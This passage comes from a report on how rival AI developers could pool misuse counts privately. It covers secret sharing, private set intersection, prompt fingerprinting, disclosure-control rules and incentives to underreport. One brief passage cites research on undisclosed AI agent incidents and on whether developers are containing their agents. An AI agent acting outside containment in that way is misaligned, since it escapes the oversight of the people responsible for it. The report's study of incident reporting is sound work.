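Prio, a system that Henry Corrigan-Gibbs and Dan Boneh of Stanford University introduced in 2017, prevents this. Suppose the members agree that no count may exceed 1,023. The developer writes 420 as ten binary digits, 0110100100, and splits each digit into shares. Each server can compute its share of 420 by multiplying its share of each digit by that digit's place value (512, 256, 128 and so on) and adding the results. Ten binary digits always make a number from 0 to 1,023, so the servers only have to check that every digit is 0 or 1.

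When the modulus is prime, a digit *b* is 0 or 1 exactly when *b* × (*b* − 1) = 0, which is another reason to use a prime. With a modulus of 10,000, a cheat could submit 625 as a "digit", because 625 × 624 = 390,000, which is 0 modulo 10,000.

Servers can add hidden numbers easily, but to multiply them they have to exchange many more messages. Prio leaves the multiplication to the developer, which knows the digits, and makes it prove that it multiplied correctly:

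1. The developer writes its multiplications as a polynomial, a formula that draws a curve, and sends each server a share of the formula.
2. The servers pick a random point that the developer could not have predicted.
3. They check whether the curve has the height there that correct multiplication would give.

Two different straight lines cross at most once, and two different curves of this kind cross at only a few points. A false proof passes only if the servers happen to pick one of those points, and the chance of that is negligible with a large enough modulus. If the proof fails, the servers discard the return without learning what was in it. Prio keeps returns secret as long as one server is honest, but it guarantees a correct total only if all the servers follow the procedure.

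Prio cannot show that a count is true. A developer that found 420 attempts but submits 42 will pass the check, because 42 is also between 0 and 1,023. To catch the false count, somebody has to look at evidence outside the calculation, for example in an audit.

Honest mistakes are also harder to find. JASON's *Secure Computation for Business Data* (2020), a study for the US Census Bureau by a group of scientists that advises the government, points out that people cannot review inputs they cannot see. Either software has to correct errors automatically or the companies have to correct their own. The collector could no longer spot a sudden drop in a developer's count and ask about it. The developer's own reporting software could flag the drop instead, by comparing the new count with the last one before splitting it into shares.

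### Counting each person once

Someone who tries three developers' models could be counted as three people. To avoid this, developers have to find out how much their lists of suspect accounts overlap, preferably without showing one another the lists.

Exchanging hashes of email addresses doesn't reliably hide the addresses from rivals. A hash function turns an address into a string of characters that nobody can convert back, but the same address always gives the same string. A rival can therefore hash every address in its own customer database, or in a leaked list of millions, and see which strings match. Phone numbers are even easier to match, because a computer can hash every possible ten-digit number. Adding a secret key to the hash doesn't help if all the members know the key, because a developer could still check whether a particular journalist was on a competitor's list.

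Private set intersection solves this for two developers. One common version works as follows:

1. Each developer turns its addresses into numbers and scrambles them by raising each one to a secret power, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime.
2. The developers swap lists, and each scrambles the other's numbers with its own secret power.
3. They shuffle the results and count how many appear on both lists.

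The method works because the scrambling can be done in either order. Suppose an address becomes 5, the prime is 23, and the developers' secret powers are 3 and 7. The first developer turns 5 into 10, because 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 23. The second turns 10 into 14. In the other order, 5 becomes 17 and then also 14. An address on both lists therefore gives a match, but neither developer can test guesses against the other's list, because it doesn't know the other's secret power.

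If the first developer has 50 suspect accounts, the second has 30, and eight addresses match, the two have seen 72 different addresses (50 + 30 − 8). A dishonest developer could still find out whether the other suspects a particular person by submitting only that person's address and seeing whether the overlap is one or zero. The members would need to set a minimum list size and stop anyone from repeating the calculation with one address changed.

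Existing methods would be fast enough to compare lists as long as Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. JASON cites a method that compares two lists of a million items in four seconds on ordinary processors, even if a participant tries to cheat, and estimates that a billion items would take a few hours. Google already uses such a method with advertisers to count purchases by people who clicked on an advertisement.

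For six developers, the overlaps between pairs aren't enough, because they don't show who appears on three or more lists. A correct count would require the overlap for every group of two or more developers, and six developers form 57 such groups. Publishing all 57 overlaps would also reveal much more than the one figure the scheme is meant to produce.

Burkhart and colleagues have a better method for this. Every member secretly marks each item on a shared list as seen or not seen. The servers combine the marks without reading them and publish only the number of items that at least one member saw. The process took under a minute and a half with 25 members and about 65,000 items.

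Nobody can list every possible email address, but developers could use a hash to sort addresses into a million numbered boxes and mark which boxes are occupied. A plain hash is safe here because nobody sees another developer's marks. Some addresses will share a box, so the count will be slightly low. For example, 10,000 different addresses would occupy about 9,950 boxes, an error of half a percent.

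The larger error comes from users who open each account with a new address. The method counts addresses, so it still counts each of these users several times. Phone numbers and payment cards are harder to change, but not every developer collects them.

SEPIA can also keep an item secret unless enough members report it. Developers could submit identifiers of accounts that had asked for help with a bioweapon, and set the threshold at three. They would all then learn of any account that at least three of them had submitted, but no others. The servers check that no member submits the same item twice, because a developer could otherwise enter an account two times and learn from the result whether anyone else had reported it. A run with 25 members submitting 30 items each took less than three and a half minutes. The method still identifies suspects to rival developers, so it needs the same protections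 for innocent users as any other exchange of suspicions.

### SCRAM

The closest precedent for pooling AI incidents is an MIT project on cyberattacks, *SCRAM* (de Castro, Lo and colleagues, 2020). Large companies encrypted records of their defences and of two years of losses, and a central server computed on them without decrypting them. Not even the server could read the result until every company had applied its own key, so each company could be sure that nothing else would be decrypted without its consent. The same rule would let one member block the result by losing its key or leaving.

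Seven companies took part in the pilot, averaging 50,000 employees and $24 billion in yearly revenue, according to MIT News' *Helping companies prioritize their cybersecurity investments*. Help Net Security also gives seven. Some accounts say six, probably because one company formatted its data wrongly. *Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (Trocoso-Pastoriza, Mermoud and colleagues, 2022) mentions that error as one of the pilot's data problems.

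The companies contributed 50 incidents and recorded which of nearly 200 standard security measures had failed in each. Three kinds of failure had each cost more than $1 million in total: failing to stop malware, letting attackers communicate over unauthorised ports (network entry points that should be closed), and managing logs poorly. All the companies said they had blocked unauthorised ports, so a survey of their defences would have missed that failure.

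With only 50 incidents, one expensive attack could change the ranking. The researchers hoped to recruit 70 or 80 companies, which they thought would let them estimate how much money is lost when particular defences fail. Many companies had been interested in joining the pilot but wanted to see the first results before contributing. AI developers may hesitate in the same way, but some would have to contribute before there were any results to see.

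The work was also laborious, because staff had to type their data into computers with no network connection. The system could only count and add. Trocoso-Pastoriza and colleagues proposed to take incident records directly from MISP, software that many security teams already use to store and exchange threat data. Members would then use the same labels for malware and would not have to retype anything. In the simplest application, each member compares its own intrusions of each type with the total for the whole group, which is almost exactly what a misuse count would offer. Several of the paper's researchers work for Tune Insight, a Swiss company, so they are not neutral judges of rival methods. But their criticism of SCRAM's data entry is fair, and it applies to any scheme in which members prepare their figures by hand.

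SCRAM hid each company's inputs, but *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 MIT thesis by Magrefty, showed that the published totals could still reveal sensitive facts about individual companies.

### Boston and Estonia

The Boston Women's Workforce Council wanted to compare pay by gender and ethnicity across the city's employers, which did not want to expose their salaries. Boston University built a system that needed only a web page and two organisations:

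1. An employer types its salary figures into a form on the web page.
2. The page adds a random number, called a mask, to each figure and sends the result to the university.
3. It encrypts the masks so that only the council can read them.
4. The university adds up the masked figures and passes on the sum with the encrypted masks. The council decrypts the masks and subtracts them.

If two employers' figures are 70 and 60 and the masks added to them are 31 and 85, the university sees 101 and 145 and passes on their sum, 246. The council subtracts the sum of the masks, 116, and gets the total, 130. Neither organisation alone can work out an employer's figure, but the two could do so together.

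JASON notes that the university's server could have changed the total without anyone noticing, so the employers had to trust it to add correctly. They also typed their real figures into a web page, so they had to trust the page or inspect its code. The designers considered a simple form essential, and they made it check for implausible salaries because nobody could clean the data later. A scheme for AI developers could easily copy the simple form and the checks.

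An Estonian example is closer to a club of AI developers. In 2011 the country's association of information technology companies used secret sharing to collect financial figures from its members, many of them competitors. *Deploying Secure Multi-Party Computation for Financial Data Analysis* (2012), by Bogdanov, Talviste and Willemson, describes how servers in separate places worked together over the internet. Based on users' feedback, the paper concludes that the method gave companies enough assurance to submit sensitive data.

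A larger Estonian study in 2015 asked whether students who worked during their degrees were less likely to graduate. Data protection rules did not allow researchers to combine tax and education records, so they split the records among three servers, run by the Ministry of Finance, another government agency and the software company Cybernetica. According to JASON, the system took 384 hours to link more than 10 million tax records with over 600,000 education records. JASON estimated in 2020 that newer methods and computers could do the same in about five hours. All three servers used Cybernetica's software, so a hidden flaw in it could have exposed all the records even if every operator was honest.

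AI developers have a similar problem with cloud computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are members of the Forum and run three of the largest cloud services. If three independent organisations all rented their servers from Google, a Google employee with enough access might be able to collect all the shares.

### A test on network traffic

Burkhart and colleagues tested whether members could learn anything from a shared total that they could not see in their own data. They used 11 days of traffic from August 2007 for the 17 biggest customers of SWITCH, the Swiss academic network. Skype, the internet phone service, failed for two days in that period, after a Windows update made huge numbers of computers restart. The researchers used the first four days to learn what was normal, then looked for unusual surges in each organisation's traffic and in the total.

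On average, 66% of the unusual periods appeared only in the total, 20% appeared in both the total and the organisation's own traffic, and 14% appeared only in its own traffic. An organisation that sees a surge in both can suspect a general cause, such as Skype, while a surge in its own traffic alone suggests a local fault or a targeted attack. When a developer's own misuse count jumps, it could compare that count with the total across developers in the same way.

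The 66% probably overstates the benefit. A surge at one large organisation can push up the total and look like a "global" event to the other 16, which may have no reason to care about it. The test also used recordings the researchers already had, so it did not show that 17 organisations would agree to join.

SEPIA computed 21 totals for 25 members in less than 1.6 seconds. *Reduce to the Max* (2011) proposed an even simpler way to add up figures such as incident records from very large numbers of participants. It, too, assumes that everyone submits correct data.

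### Matching suspicious prompts

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of these methods on misuse counts from rival AI developers. The nearest work is on recognising the same attack in different places. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) address a problem inside large companies such as their employer, Microsoft. Privacy rules can stop one AI service from sharing a malicious prompt with another at the same company, so an attack that one detects may go unnoticed in the other for months.

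BinaryShield turns the prompt into a fingerprint that the services can compare:

1. Software replaces names, account numbers and other personal details with labels such as "[PERSON]".
2. A language model converts the text into a list of numbers, 768 in the main tests, that represents its meaning. Prompts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The system keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 for positive and 0 for the rest.
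4. It flips some of these bits at random. This is a form of differential privacy, which means adding measured random noise to a result so that it reveals little about any one contributor.
5. The service sends the fingerprint to the others, which search their logs for fingerprints that differ in few enough bits and report back how many they found.

A setting called α controls the amount of noise. The system keeps each bit with probability e^α ÷ (e^α + 1), so at α = 2 it keeps 88% of bits and flips about 92 of the 768. At α = 1 it flips about 207.

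The researchers had GPT-4o paraphrase known attacks and tested whether BinaryShield could match each paraphrase to its original. At α = 2, it found 95% of the true pairs, and 92% of the pairs it reported were correct. SimHash, an older fingerprinting method, found 80% of the true pairs, and 75% of the pairs it reported were correct. In a second test, the researchers mixed the attacks with ordinary conversations, for a total of 100,000 entries. BinaryShield ranked the right prompt first 79% of the time, compared with 85% for the same kind of search without privacy protection, but BinaryShield was 38 times faster. It did much worse with more noise, ranking the right prompt first only 44% of the time with 50,000 entries and α = 1.

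These results are accurate enough to help an investigator who can read the top few matches, but not to produce reliable counts. The first test used equal numbers of matching and unrelated pairs, and its error rates imply that about 8% of the unrelated pairs looked like matches. At that rate, a search of 100,000 unrelated prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A stricter cut-off would reduce false matches but miss more real attacks.

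The privacy guarantee for a whole prompt is also extremely loose, because the setting α = 2 applies separately to each of the fingerprint's 768 bits. If a rival has two guesses, one of them right, and their fingerprints differ in 300 bits, the noisy fingerprint will differ from the right one in about 92 bits and from the wrong one in about 320. The rival can then easily tell which prompt the user sent. Gill and colleagues did not test whether someone could reconstruct a prompt without guessing it first. They tested only English prompts, and they leave the choice of α to each organisation.

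Inside one company these limits may be acceptable, because employees work under the same rules and contracts. Rival developers would take a larger risk with their customers' prompts. They could reduce it by fingerprinting only prompts that an investigator had confirmed as attacks, so that questions from a novelist flagged by mistake would never leave the company. They would also all have to use the same language model to produce the fingerprints.

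### When six developers need cryptography

Adding up counts from six developers would take almost no computing. JASON rejected fully homomorphic encryption, which allows any calculation on encrypted data, as too slow for the Census Bureau's large datasets, but a few dozen counts each quarter are a far smaller job. Most of the expense would be staff, because the scheme would need independent server operators, someone to audit the software, and engineers at six companies to install and maintain it. The cryptography also would not settle the members' arguments about what counts as an attempt.

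The cryptography would not protect a developer from lawsuits over its own records, because the developer still has its count of 420 on file and a court can order it to hand that over. It mainly hides the count from the collector, anyone who breaks into the collector's systems, and the other members. If developers already trust an accounting firm with more sensitive secrets, they may see little benefit in hiding a misuse count from it.

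A trusted collector is also better while a scheme is new. In the first few quarters, members will misread the definitions and send figures in the wrong format, as one company did in SCRAM, and someone has to see the figures to catch these mistakes. Descriptions of incidents and near misses will always need a human reader, because nobody can learn what went wrong from a total.

Secret sharing is more worthwhile for conversation volumes than for misuse counts, because volumes are more commercially sensitive. The servers can add up the volumes and publish only the combined rate, so no collector holds a list of six companies' sales trends. Volumes are also easier to define than misuse, so unnoticed mistakes are less likely.

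Servers can also check whether any developer supplied more than 25% of a total, an antitrust limit, without seeing the figures. They compare four times each hidden count with the sum, and could withhold the total if any count is over the limit. With five servers, SEPIA could make 86 such comparisons a second, so six would take very little time.

Cryptography is most justified for counting distinct people, because the alternative is to give one organisation the identifiers of everyone six companies suspect of misuse, including those they suspect wrongly. A leak of that list would do much more harm than a leak of six totals, and plain hashes of the identifiers would not prevent that harm.

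Developers can build such a system with existing methods, but official standards are still in progress. NIST has called for proposals for cryptography that splits a task among several parties, and its 2026 workshop included 25 previews of planned submissions. Until standards exist, the members will have to pay experts to check whatever software they choose, and a start-up with a small security team will have to rely on the experts' judgment.

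## Publishing totals without exposing a member

Cryptography can keep six developers' figures secret while the total is calculated, but the total can then reveal one of them. Each developer can subtract its own figure from the total. In the running example, the developer that reported 260 misuse attempts can subtract them from the total of 1,000 and learn that the other five reported 740. The National Institute of Statistical Sciences' *Secure Statistical Analysis of Distributed Data* (2014) acknowledges that even a perfectly secure calculation allows this.

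If the five smallest developers pool their figures, they can subtract their combined 580 from the total and learn that the largest reported exactly 420. Someone could also do this without the developers cooperating. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide for statistical offices, mentions an adviser who works for several companies and therefore already knows their figures. A law firm with five of the developers as clients would be in the same position. If five developers published their own counts, anyone could work out the sixth's.

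### The rules statistical offices use

When a few companies dominate an industry, a published total can reveal one company's figures. Statistical offices therefore test each total against a set of rules and usually withhold any that fail.

The simplest rule is a minimum number of contributors. British law requires any business statistic to be based on at least five returns, according to the Government Analysis Function's *An introduction to Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* (2026). A scheme with six developers would meet that minimum, but it would have to stop publishing if two of them left.

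A minimum number of contributors does little to protect members if one of them supplies nearly all of the total. Under the dominance rule, a total is unsafe if its largest contributors supply more than a set share. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) gives example limits of 60% or 75% for the largest contributor and 90% for the largest two. The former antitrust safety zone had the same kind of rule, with a much stricter limit of 25%.

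The p% rule measures the risk from a rival more directly. A total is unsafe if the second-largest contributor can estimate the largest one's figure to within p%. The second-largest gets the closest estimate because it has the most to subtract. Its estimate is too high by whatever the smaller contributors reported, so a total is safe if:

(total − largest − second-largest) ÷ largest ≥ p ÷ 100

Offices typically set p between 5 and 25. The table shows the rules applied to the running example and to a group in which one developer dominates.

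| | Balanced group | Lopsided group |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse attempts | 420, 260, 150, 90, 50, 30 | 900, 60, 20, 10, 6, 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the largest | 42% | 90% |
| Share of the largest two | 68% | 96% |
| Second developer's estimate of the largest | 1,000 − 260 = 740 | 1,000 − 60 = 940 |
| Overestimate | 76% | 4.4% |
| Result at p = 15 | Safe | Unsafe |

A dominance rule that looks only at the largest contributor can miss a serious leak. Suppose six developers report counts of 500, 490, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The largest supplies half the total of 1,000, well within a 60% limit, but the second largest can subtract its own 490 and estimate the largest's count as 510, an error of 2%. A limit on the combined share of the two largest would block this total. But sdcTools prefers the p% rule because a limit on two contributors also blocks some totals that are safe enough to publish.

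Even the p% rule may be too lenient for AI developers, because it assumes that the second-largest knows almost nothing about the smaller ones, and developers watch one another closely. If the second developer in the balanced group can guess the combined 320 attempts of the four smallest to within 10%, it can estimate the largest developer's count at between 388 and 452, which is within 8% of the truth. At p = 15, the total becomes unsafe once the second developer can guess the 320 to within about 20%. sdcTools describes an extension of the rule that accounts for such guesses, and an AI scheme should probably use it. Alliances are a smaller risk, since four developers would have to pool their figures to estimate the largest developer's count to within 15%.

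Offices keep their value of p secret. If the second developer knew that the total passed at p = 15, it could conclude that the largest developer reported no more than 643 attempts, because the total would have failed with any higher figure.

### Comparing one release with another

A total that is safe to publish by itself can expose a member when compared with another total. Suppose a seventh developer joins, and the collector adds its past figures to old quarters to keep the trend comparable. If the total for last spring rises from 1,000 to 1,130, readers can work out that the new member had 130 attempts. Statisticians call this differencing. The same risk is why ORX keeps the past records of banks that leave.

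Corrections can also expose a member. Members need to fix old figures and note changes in their detectors. But if a quarter's total goes from 1,000 to 1,050 and the notes say that one named developer found some missed cases, readers know it missed 50. The collector could publish all corrections together once a year and leave names out of the notes, but some figures would then stay wrong for months after the collector knew about the error.

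A news story can also lead readers to link a published total to one developer. Suppose ransomware attempts usually total about 200 a quarter, then jump to 520 in the quarter when a newspaper reports that criminals have been using one company's model. Readers will attribute most of the extra 320 to that company, rightly or wrongly. The p% rule doesn't account for news coverage, so someone at the collector has to check the news before each release.

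Inconsistent categories cause a subtler leak. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of one table with an age group of 0 to 4 and another with 0 to 5, which together reveal the number of five-year-olds. If an AI scheme counted phishing as fraud in one table but not in another, the difference between the two fraud totals would be the number of phishing attempts. The collector should fix its categories in advance and refuse requests for special totals, such as the total for all members except one.

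Rates can reveal totals that the collector meant to keep confidential. If the collector publishes 1,000 attempts and a rate of 0.5 per million conversations, anyone can work out that members handled about two billion conversations. A developer that handled 600 million of them then knows that its rivals handled the other 1.4 billion. The collector should therefore test the conversation volumes against the p% rule too, or round the rate. If a published 0.5 could mean 0.45 to 0.55, readers can work out only that the volume is between about 1.8 and 2.2 billion.

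The collector also can't control what others publish. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in US employment statistics, which have 54 separate owners. One state's release, combined with the national figures, could undo the protection of another state's data. In an AI scheme, the collector would have to check its tables against California's yearly incident report and the developers' own transparency pages.

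### Narrow categories

Dividing totals into more categories makes it more likely that a figure comes mostly from one member. If only one member offers voice cloning, the industry total for attempts to clone someone's voice is that member's own count.

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents with AI agents, recommends categories coarse enough for each to contain enough reports. This helps protect the people involved in an incident, but to protect developers, the collector also has to count how many developers contributed to each category. A category with 500 reports from one developer exposes that developer more than a category with five reports from five developers exposes any of them.

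Withholding one unsafe figure is rarely enough to hide it. Suppose the collector publishes a total of 1,000, with 640 attempts at fraud and 330 at ransomware, but withholds the figure for biological weapons. Readers can subtract to find that it is 30. To prevent this, the collector has to withhold a second figure, such as the one for ransomware, so that readers know only that the two add up to 360. The Government Analysis Function warns that protecting one unsafe figure can require withholding up to three others.

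A total of zero reveals every member's count, since each must also be zero. Members may not mind revealing this if the subject is biological weapons. A total of one is more awkward, because the member that reported the case learns that no other member had one.

### Adding noise

The collector can also apply differential privacy, which BinaryShield uses on single prompts, to a total. Differential privacy requires that if two sets of records differ only in one contributor's data, every possible published result is at most e^ε times as likely under one set as under the other. A lower ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 1, no result can be more than about 2.7 times as likely with the contributor's data as without it.

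NIST's 2023 draft of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (final version by Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) describes a privacy parameter (epsilon) of 1 or less as conservative. Many organisations have used values up to 20, which do not always protect people in practice.

The usual method for a single count draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 × (the most that one contributor can change the total) ÷ ε. The amount of noise therefore depends heavily on whom the collector wants to protect:

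| Whom the noise protects | Most they can add | Standard deviation at ε = 1 | Where a total of 1,000 would land 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One actor | 1 | 1.4 | 997 to 1,003 |
| One developer, with its count capped at 500 | 500 | 707 | −498 to 2,498 |

Protecting an actor takes very little noise. *PriPeARL* (2018) describes how LinkedIn used similar noise in its analytics to hide any single action by a user. An actor with accounts at three developers could add three to the total, so protecting them would take three times the noise, which is still only about four attempts.

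Noise just large enough to hide one actor is too small to hide a developer's contribution. NIST's draft illustrates this with a customer who buys 610 of the 632 pumpkin spice lattes a coffee stand sells in a month. Noise that conceals one latte still lets a rival see that somebody bought hundreds. Likewise, if the collector protects only individual actors, the second developer can subtract its 260 and learn that the others reported 740, give or take three.

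Protecting a whole developer takes so much noise that the total becomes useless. The noise would have a standard deviation of 707, so the published figure would be negative about one time in 15, and a doubling of misuse could look like a fall. In the lopsided group, the cap would also cut the largest developer's count from 900 to 500, and the total from 1,000 to 600, before the collector added any noise.

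Raising ε to 10 would reduce the standard deviation to 71, but a result could then be up to 22,000 times as likely with a developer's data as without it, which is a very weak guarantee. Repeated releases also weaken the protection, because their ε values add up. To keep a developer's total ε for the year at 1, the collector would have to use 0.25 each quarter, which raises the standard deviation to about 2,800. More members would help much more. If 100 developers reported an average of 167 attempts each, a standard deviation of 707 would be about 4% of the total.

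Webb and colleagues argue that hiding whether a large company is in the data is often pointless, because everybody knows it exists. As a compromise, they propose hiding its exact value within a range. In a simplified version, the collector could add enough noise to make it hard to tell a count of 420 from any other count within 50 of it. At ε = 1, the noise would need a standard deviation of 71, and the published total would usually be within 150 of the true one. Readers could detect a doubling of misuse but not a 5% rise. Webb and colleagues tested their more refined version on employment data covering millions of workplaces, so it would need a separate trial on a group of six.

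Noise has also become politically controversial in the United States. The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned it in new statistics from the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, starting in June. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) says noise had raised concerns about the figures' accuracy and trustworthiness. APDU (2026), an association of data users, objects that the order makes it harder for the agencies to protect confidential data and limits the detail they can publish. The ban would not apply to a private AI scheme, but some readers will probably distrust a count that the collector has deliberately altered.

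### Choosing a remedy

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, calls anonymising and aggregating incident data "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That is plausible for insurers with thousands of customers, but with six developers, every way of protecting a member's identity means losing something readers would want.

| Remedy | What it hides | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
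| Broader categories | Figures that come mostly from one developer | A rise in one kind of misuse can disappear inside a larger total |
| Delay | Current trends at a rival | Late warnings, and no protection against later lawsuits |
| Ranges | The exact total, so subtraction is less precise | Small changes |
| Index of change | The number of attempts | Nobody can work out how common misuse is |
| Suppression | The unsafe figure | That figure, and often others beside it |
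| Restricted circulation | Everything, from outsiders | Public scrutiny |

Publishing ranges works well against members who subtract their own count from the total to estimate the others'. If the collector publishes "750 to 1,250" instead of 1,000, the second developer can subtract its own 260 and learn only that the other five reported between 490 and 990 combined. For small counts, British statisticians prefer to round to multiples of five, so a published zero usually means anything from zero to four. Rounding would hide a developer's single bioweapon case, but it would also hide the difference between none and four, which readers would care about a great deal.

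An index sets one quarter to 100 and reports later quarters relative to it. It protects members better when their counts are similar than when one developer dominates the total. If the dominant developer's count rises from 900 to 1,080 and the others' combined count stays at 100, the index rises to 118, revealing growth close to that developer's own 20%.

Suppression can remove most of a publication. Webb and colleagues report that about 60% of the 3.6 million statistics in the main US tables of employment and wages are suppressed. A gap can also lead readers to suspect that one contributor dominates the category.

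Restricted circulation protects developers from journalists and plaintiffs but not from rival developers, who can subtract their own figures from a total to narrow down what the others reported. Gekker and colleagues list access-controlled sharing among trusted peers as work still to be done. Such sharing suits detailed tables that help engineers, provided those tables pass the same tests as public ones.

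A sensible order is to combine categories first, then wait until the figures are more than three months old, then publish a range if the exact total could still expose a member. The collector should withhold a figure only if the range could expose a member too. The Department of Commerce has adopted a similar order for its statistics, publishing coarser figures first and suppressing figures only as a last resort.

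The collector can also ask the dominant developer for permission to publish a total that the rules would otherwise block. Suppose the developer with 900 attempts agrees in writing. The count to protect is then the next largest, 60. The dominant developer can subtract its own 900 from the total and get 100, which overestimates the 60 by 67%, so the total now passes at p = 15.

### Publishing figures by name

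These precautions would be unnecessary if every developer published its figures under its own name. Customers could then compare developers, and a regulator could see which one to question. An anonymous total puts no pressure on any particular developer, whereas three companies improved their child-abuse reports around the time NCMEC named them among the worst.

Developers have also given the public little reason to rely on what they choose to release. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which surveyed how organisations handle reports of AI flaws, found little evidence that developers publish such reports or share them with competitors. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares undisclosed incidents to the "dark figure" of crimes that never reach the police. It points out that the evaluator Transluce has traced agent activity back to March 2026 and possibly to November 2025, two months before any incident developers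 have disclosed. The paper calls for a count of contained cases as well as failures. A total could supply that count, but only figures for each named developer would show whether that developer was containing its agents or had just been lucky.

The main objection to publishing misuse counts by developer name is that the developers that search hardest for misuse would be penalized for finding more of it. In the running example, a newspaper would praise the developer that reported 30 attempts, even though its figure was low because its detectors were weak. Statistical offices have also found that companies may refuse to answer, or answer inaccurately, if they expect a rival to see their figures.

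*Beyond Predictable Paths* cites European aviation as evidence that a duty to report can work without exposing the reporter. EU rules require airlines and others to report certain safety events, and require the authorities to remove identifying details. This example supports compulsory reporting more than it supports secrecy, and it does not rule out treating some events differently.

Serious incidents with outside victims should be made public, with the developer named. The victims already know or ought to know, outsiders can often check the facts, and a developer gains less by not looking for such incidents. Misuse attempts should stay in a pooled total until members measure their detection rates in the same way. After that, publishing each member's rate by name, with a range for the true figure, would be fair and much more useful than an anonymous total.

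Until then, any developer may still want to publish its own count, as Anthropic already does with banned accounts. Each published count exposes the other members a little more. Once four of the six have published, each of the remaining two can work out the other's exact figure from the total. Members should give the collector notice before they publish, so it can switch from an exact total to a range.

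## Keeping reporters honest

An anonymous total protects developers that report misuse attempts honestly, but it also hides underreporting. If a developer found 420 attempts and reported only 200, the published total would be 780 instead of 1,000, and readers could not tell that any were missing.

A developer might deliberately underreport incidents because a low total weakens the case for regulation, or because its lawyers would rather not have a high count on file. Deliberate underreporting can look just like detection bias to outsiders.

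### Ways to game a count

| Method | Example | What the collector may see |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow definition | Counting a ransomware request only if the model complied | A low count beside a high number of banned accounts |
| Weak monitoring | Leaving a classifier switched off for one product | A rate that stays low when everyone else's rises |
| Late reporting | Sending in an incident the week after the total comes out | Old quarters that the member keeps revising upwards |
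| Reclassification | Recording a break-in as a software bug | One category shrinks while its neighbour grows by the same amount |
| Withholding | Submitting zeros while reading the other members' tables | Empty or near-identical returns, quarter after quarter |
| Over-reporting | Counting every rude prompt as an attempt | More reports, but fewer that survive a second look |

A developer could over-report to look vigilant, or to encourage strict rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

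All these signs have innocent explanations, so they justify questions but not fines. The collector can notice most of them only by reading individual returns, which it cannot do if the members use secret sharing. Weak monitoring is probably the hardest to punish, because a developer that decides not to buy a better classifier has not lied, and its return will match its records.

### Banks that changed their ratings

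The best evidence that rivals distort what they share comes from Argentina's credit register. In April 1998 the central bank announced that from July it would show lenders one another's ratings of about 540,000 smaller borrowers. Until then it had shared ratings only for borrowers who were in default or owed more than $200,000 in total. For three months, banks knew that competitors would soon see their ratings of the smaller borrowers but could not yet see their competitors' ratings, so any changes they made were not reactions to another bank's opinion.

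Banks rated borrowers from 1, the best, to 5. Ratings of 3 to 5 depended mainly on missed payments, but each bank used its own judgment to choose between 1 and 2. That judgment helped predict defaults. Within six months, 3.6% of borrowers rated 1 had defaulted, compared with 21% of those rated 2.

*Information Sharing and Rating Manipulation* (Giannetti, Liberti and Sturgess, 2016) compared borrowers who owed $150,000 to $200,000 with borrowers who owed $200,000 to $250,000, whose ratings rival banks could already see. Over three months, banks became about 3 percentage points more likely in a given month to downgrade a top-rated borrower who had no other lender, compared with a usual rate of about 1%. A worse rating made a good customer less attractive to competitors.

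Banks did the opposite with weaker borrowers who had several lenders. The banks became 8.9 percentage points more likely to raise a rating from 2 to 1, compared with a base of 16%, apparently because a poor rating might have led other lenders to pull out and pushed the borrower into default.

Two findings count against the explanation that the banks were only correcting their files before others saw them. More accurate files should have predicted defaults better, but the ratings became less informative. Banks also did not become more likely to downgrade top-rated borrowers to 3, 4 or 5, where records of missed payments would have contradicted them. The manipulation also seems to have worked. Borrowers whom banks had downgraded in those months became more dependent on local banks and got less credit from foreign ones, while other top-rated borrowers gained access to new lenders. The study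 had only 389 borrowers below the threshold, and it shows a pattern across them but does not identify which ratings were false.

The banks misreported borrowers' ratings even though the central bank audited a random sample of each bank's loans every month. An auditor can check whether a borrower missed a payment but can hardly prove that a rating of 2 should have been a 1. The banks raised some ratings and lowered others, so there was no general inflation for a regulator to notice.

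In a misuse count, judging intent or severity is equivalent to choosing between 1 and 2. The number of accounts a developer banned for ransomware is much easier to check than the number it considered "serious". A collector could also borrow the study's method by asking members for the classifications they made before they knew anyone else would see the results, then looking for a sudden change afterwards.

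### Card companies that stopped reporting

American credit card companies report to credit bureaus by choice, and they openly stopped reporting how much each customer paid each month. This figure distinguishes customers who clear their balance from those who pay only the minimum, so it helps competitors find the customers they want.

According to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Why the largest credit card companies are suppressing actual payment data*, the share of card accounts in credit records that included the actual payment amount fell from 88% at the end of 2013 to 40% by 2015. One large company stopped reporting it, and others soon followed. The bureau wrote to six of the biggest companies and concluded from their answers that they had withheld the data to make it harder for rivals to offer their best customers a better deal. It did not investigate whether they had colluded.

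One card issuer said it stopped reporting credit data because others had, which put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to American Banker's *CFPB hammers big card issuers for 'suppressing' credit reporting data*. Another did not think reporting was worth the cost. Each decision to stop made the next one easier to justify, and a voluntary AI scheme with six members could lose the rest in the same way after one left.

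The CFPB's *New report explores the prevalence of actual payment information*, which used a sample of about five million credit records, found that card companies supplied actual payment amounts for nearly all their accounts or for none, which made the gap easy to find. Companies that withheld the amounts still reported balances and credit limits. A collector of incident reports should therefore let members leave a box blank and publish how many did. If it requires a number in every box, a reluctant member may invent one, which does more harm than a blank.

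### When honesty pays

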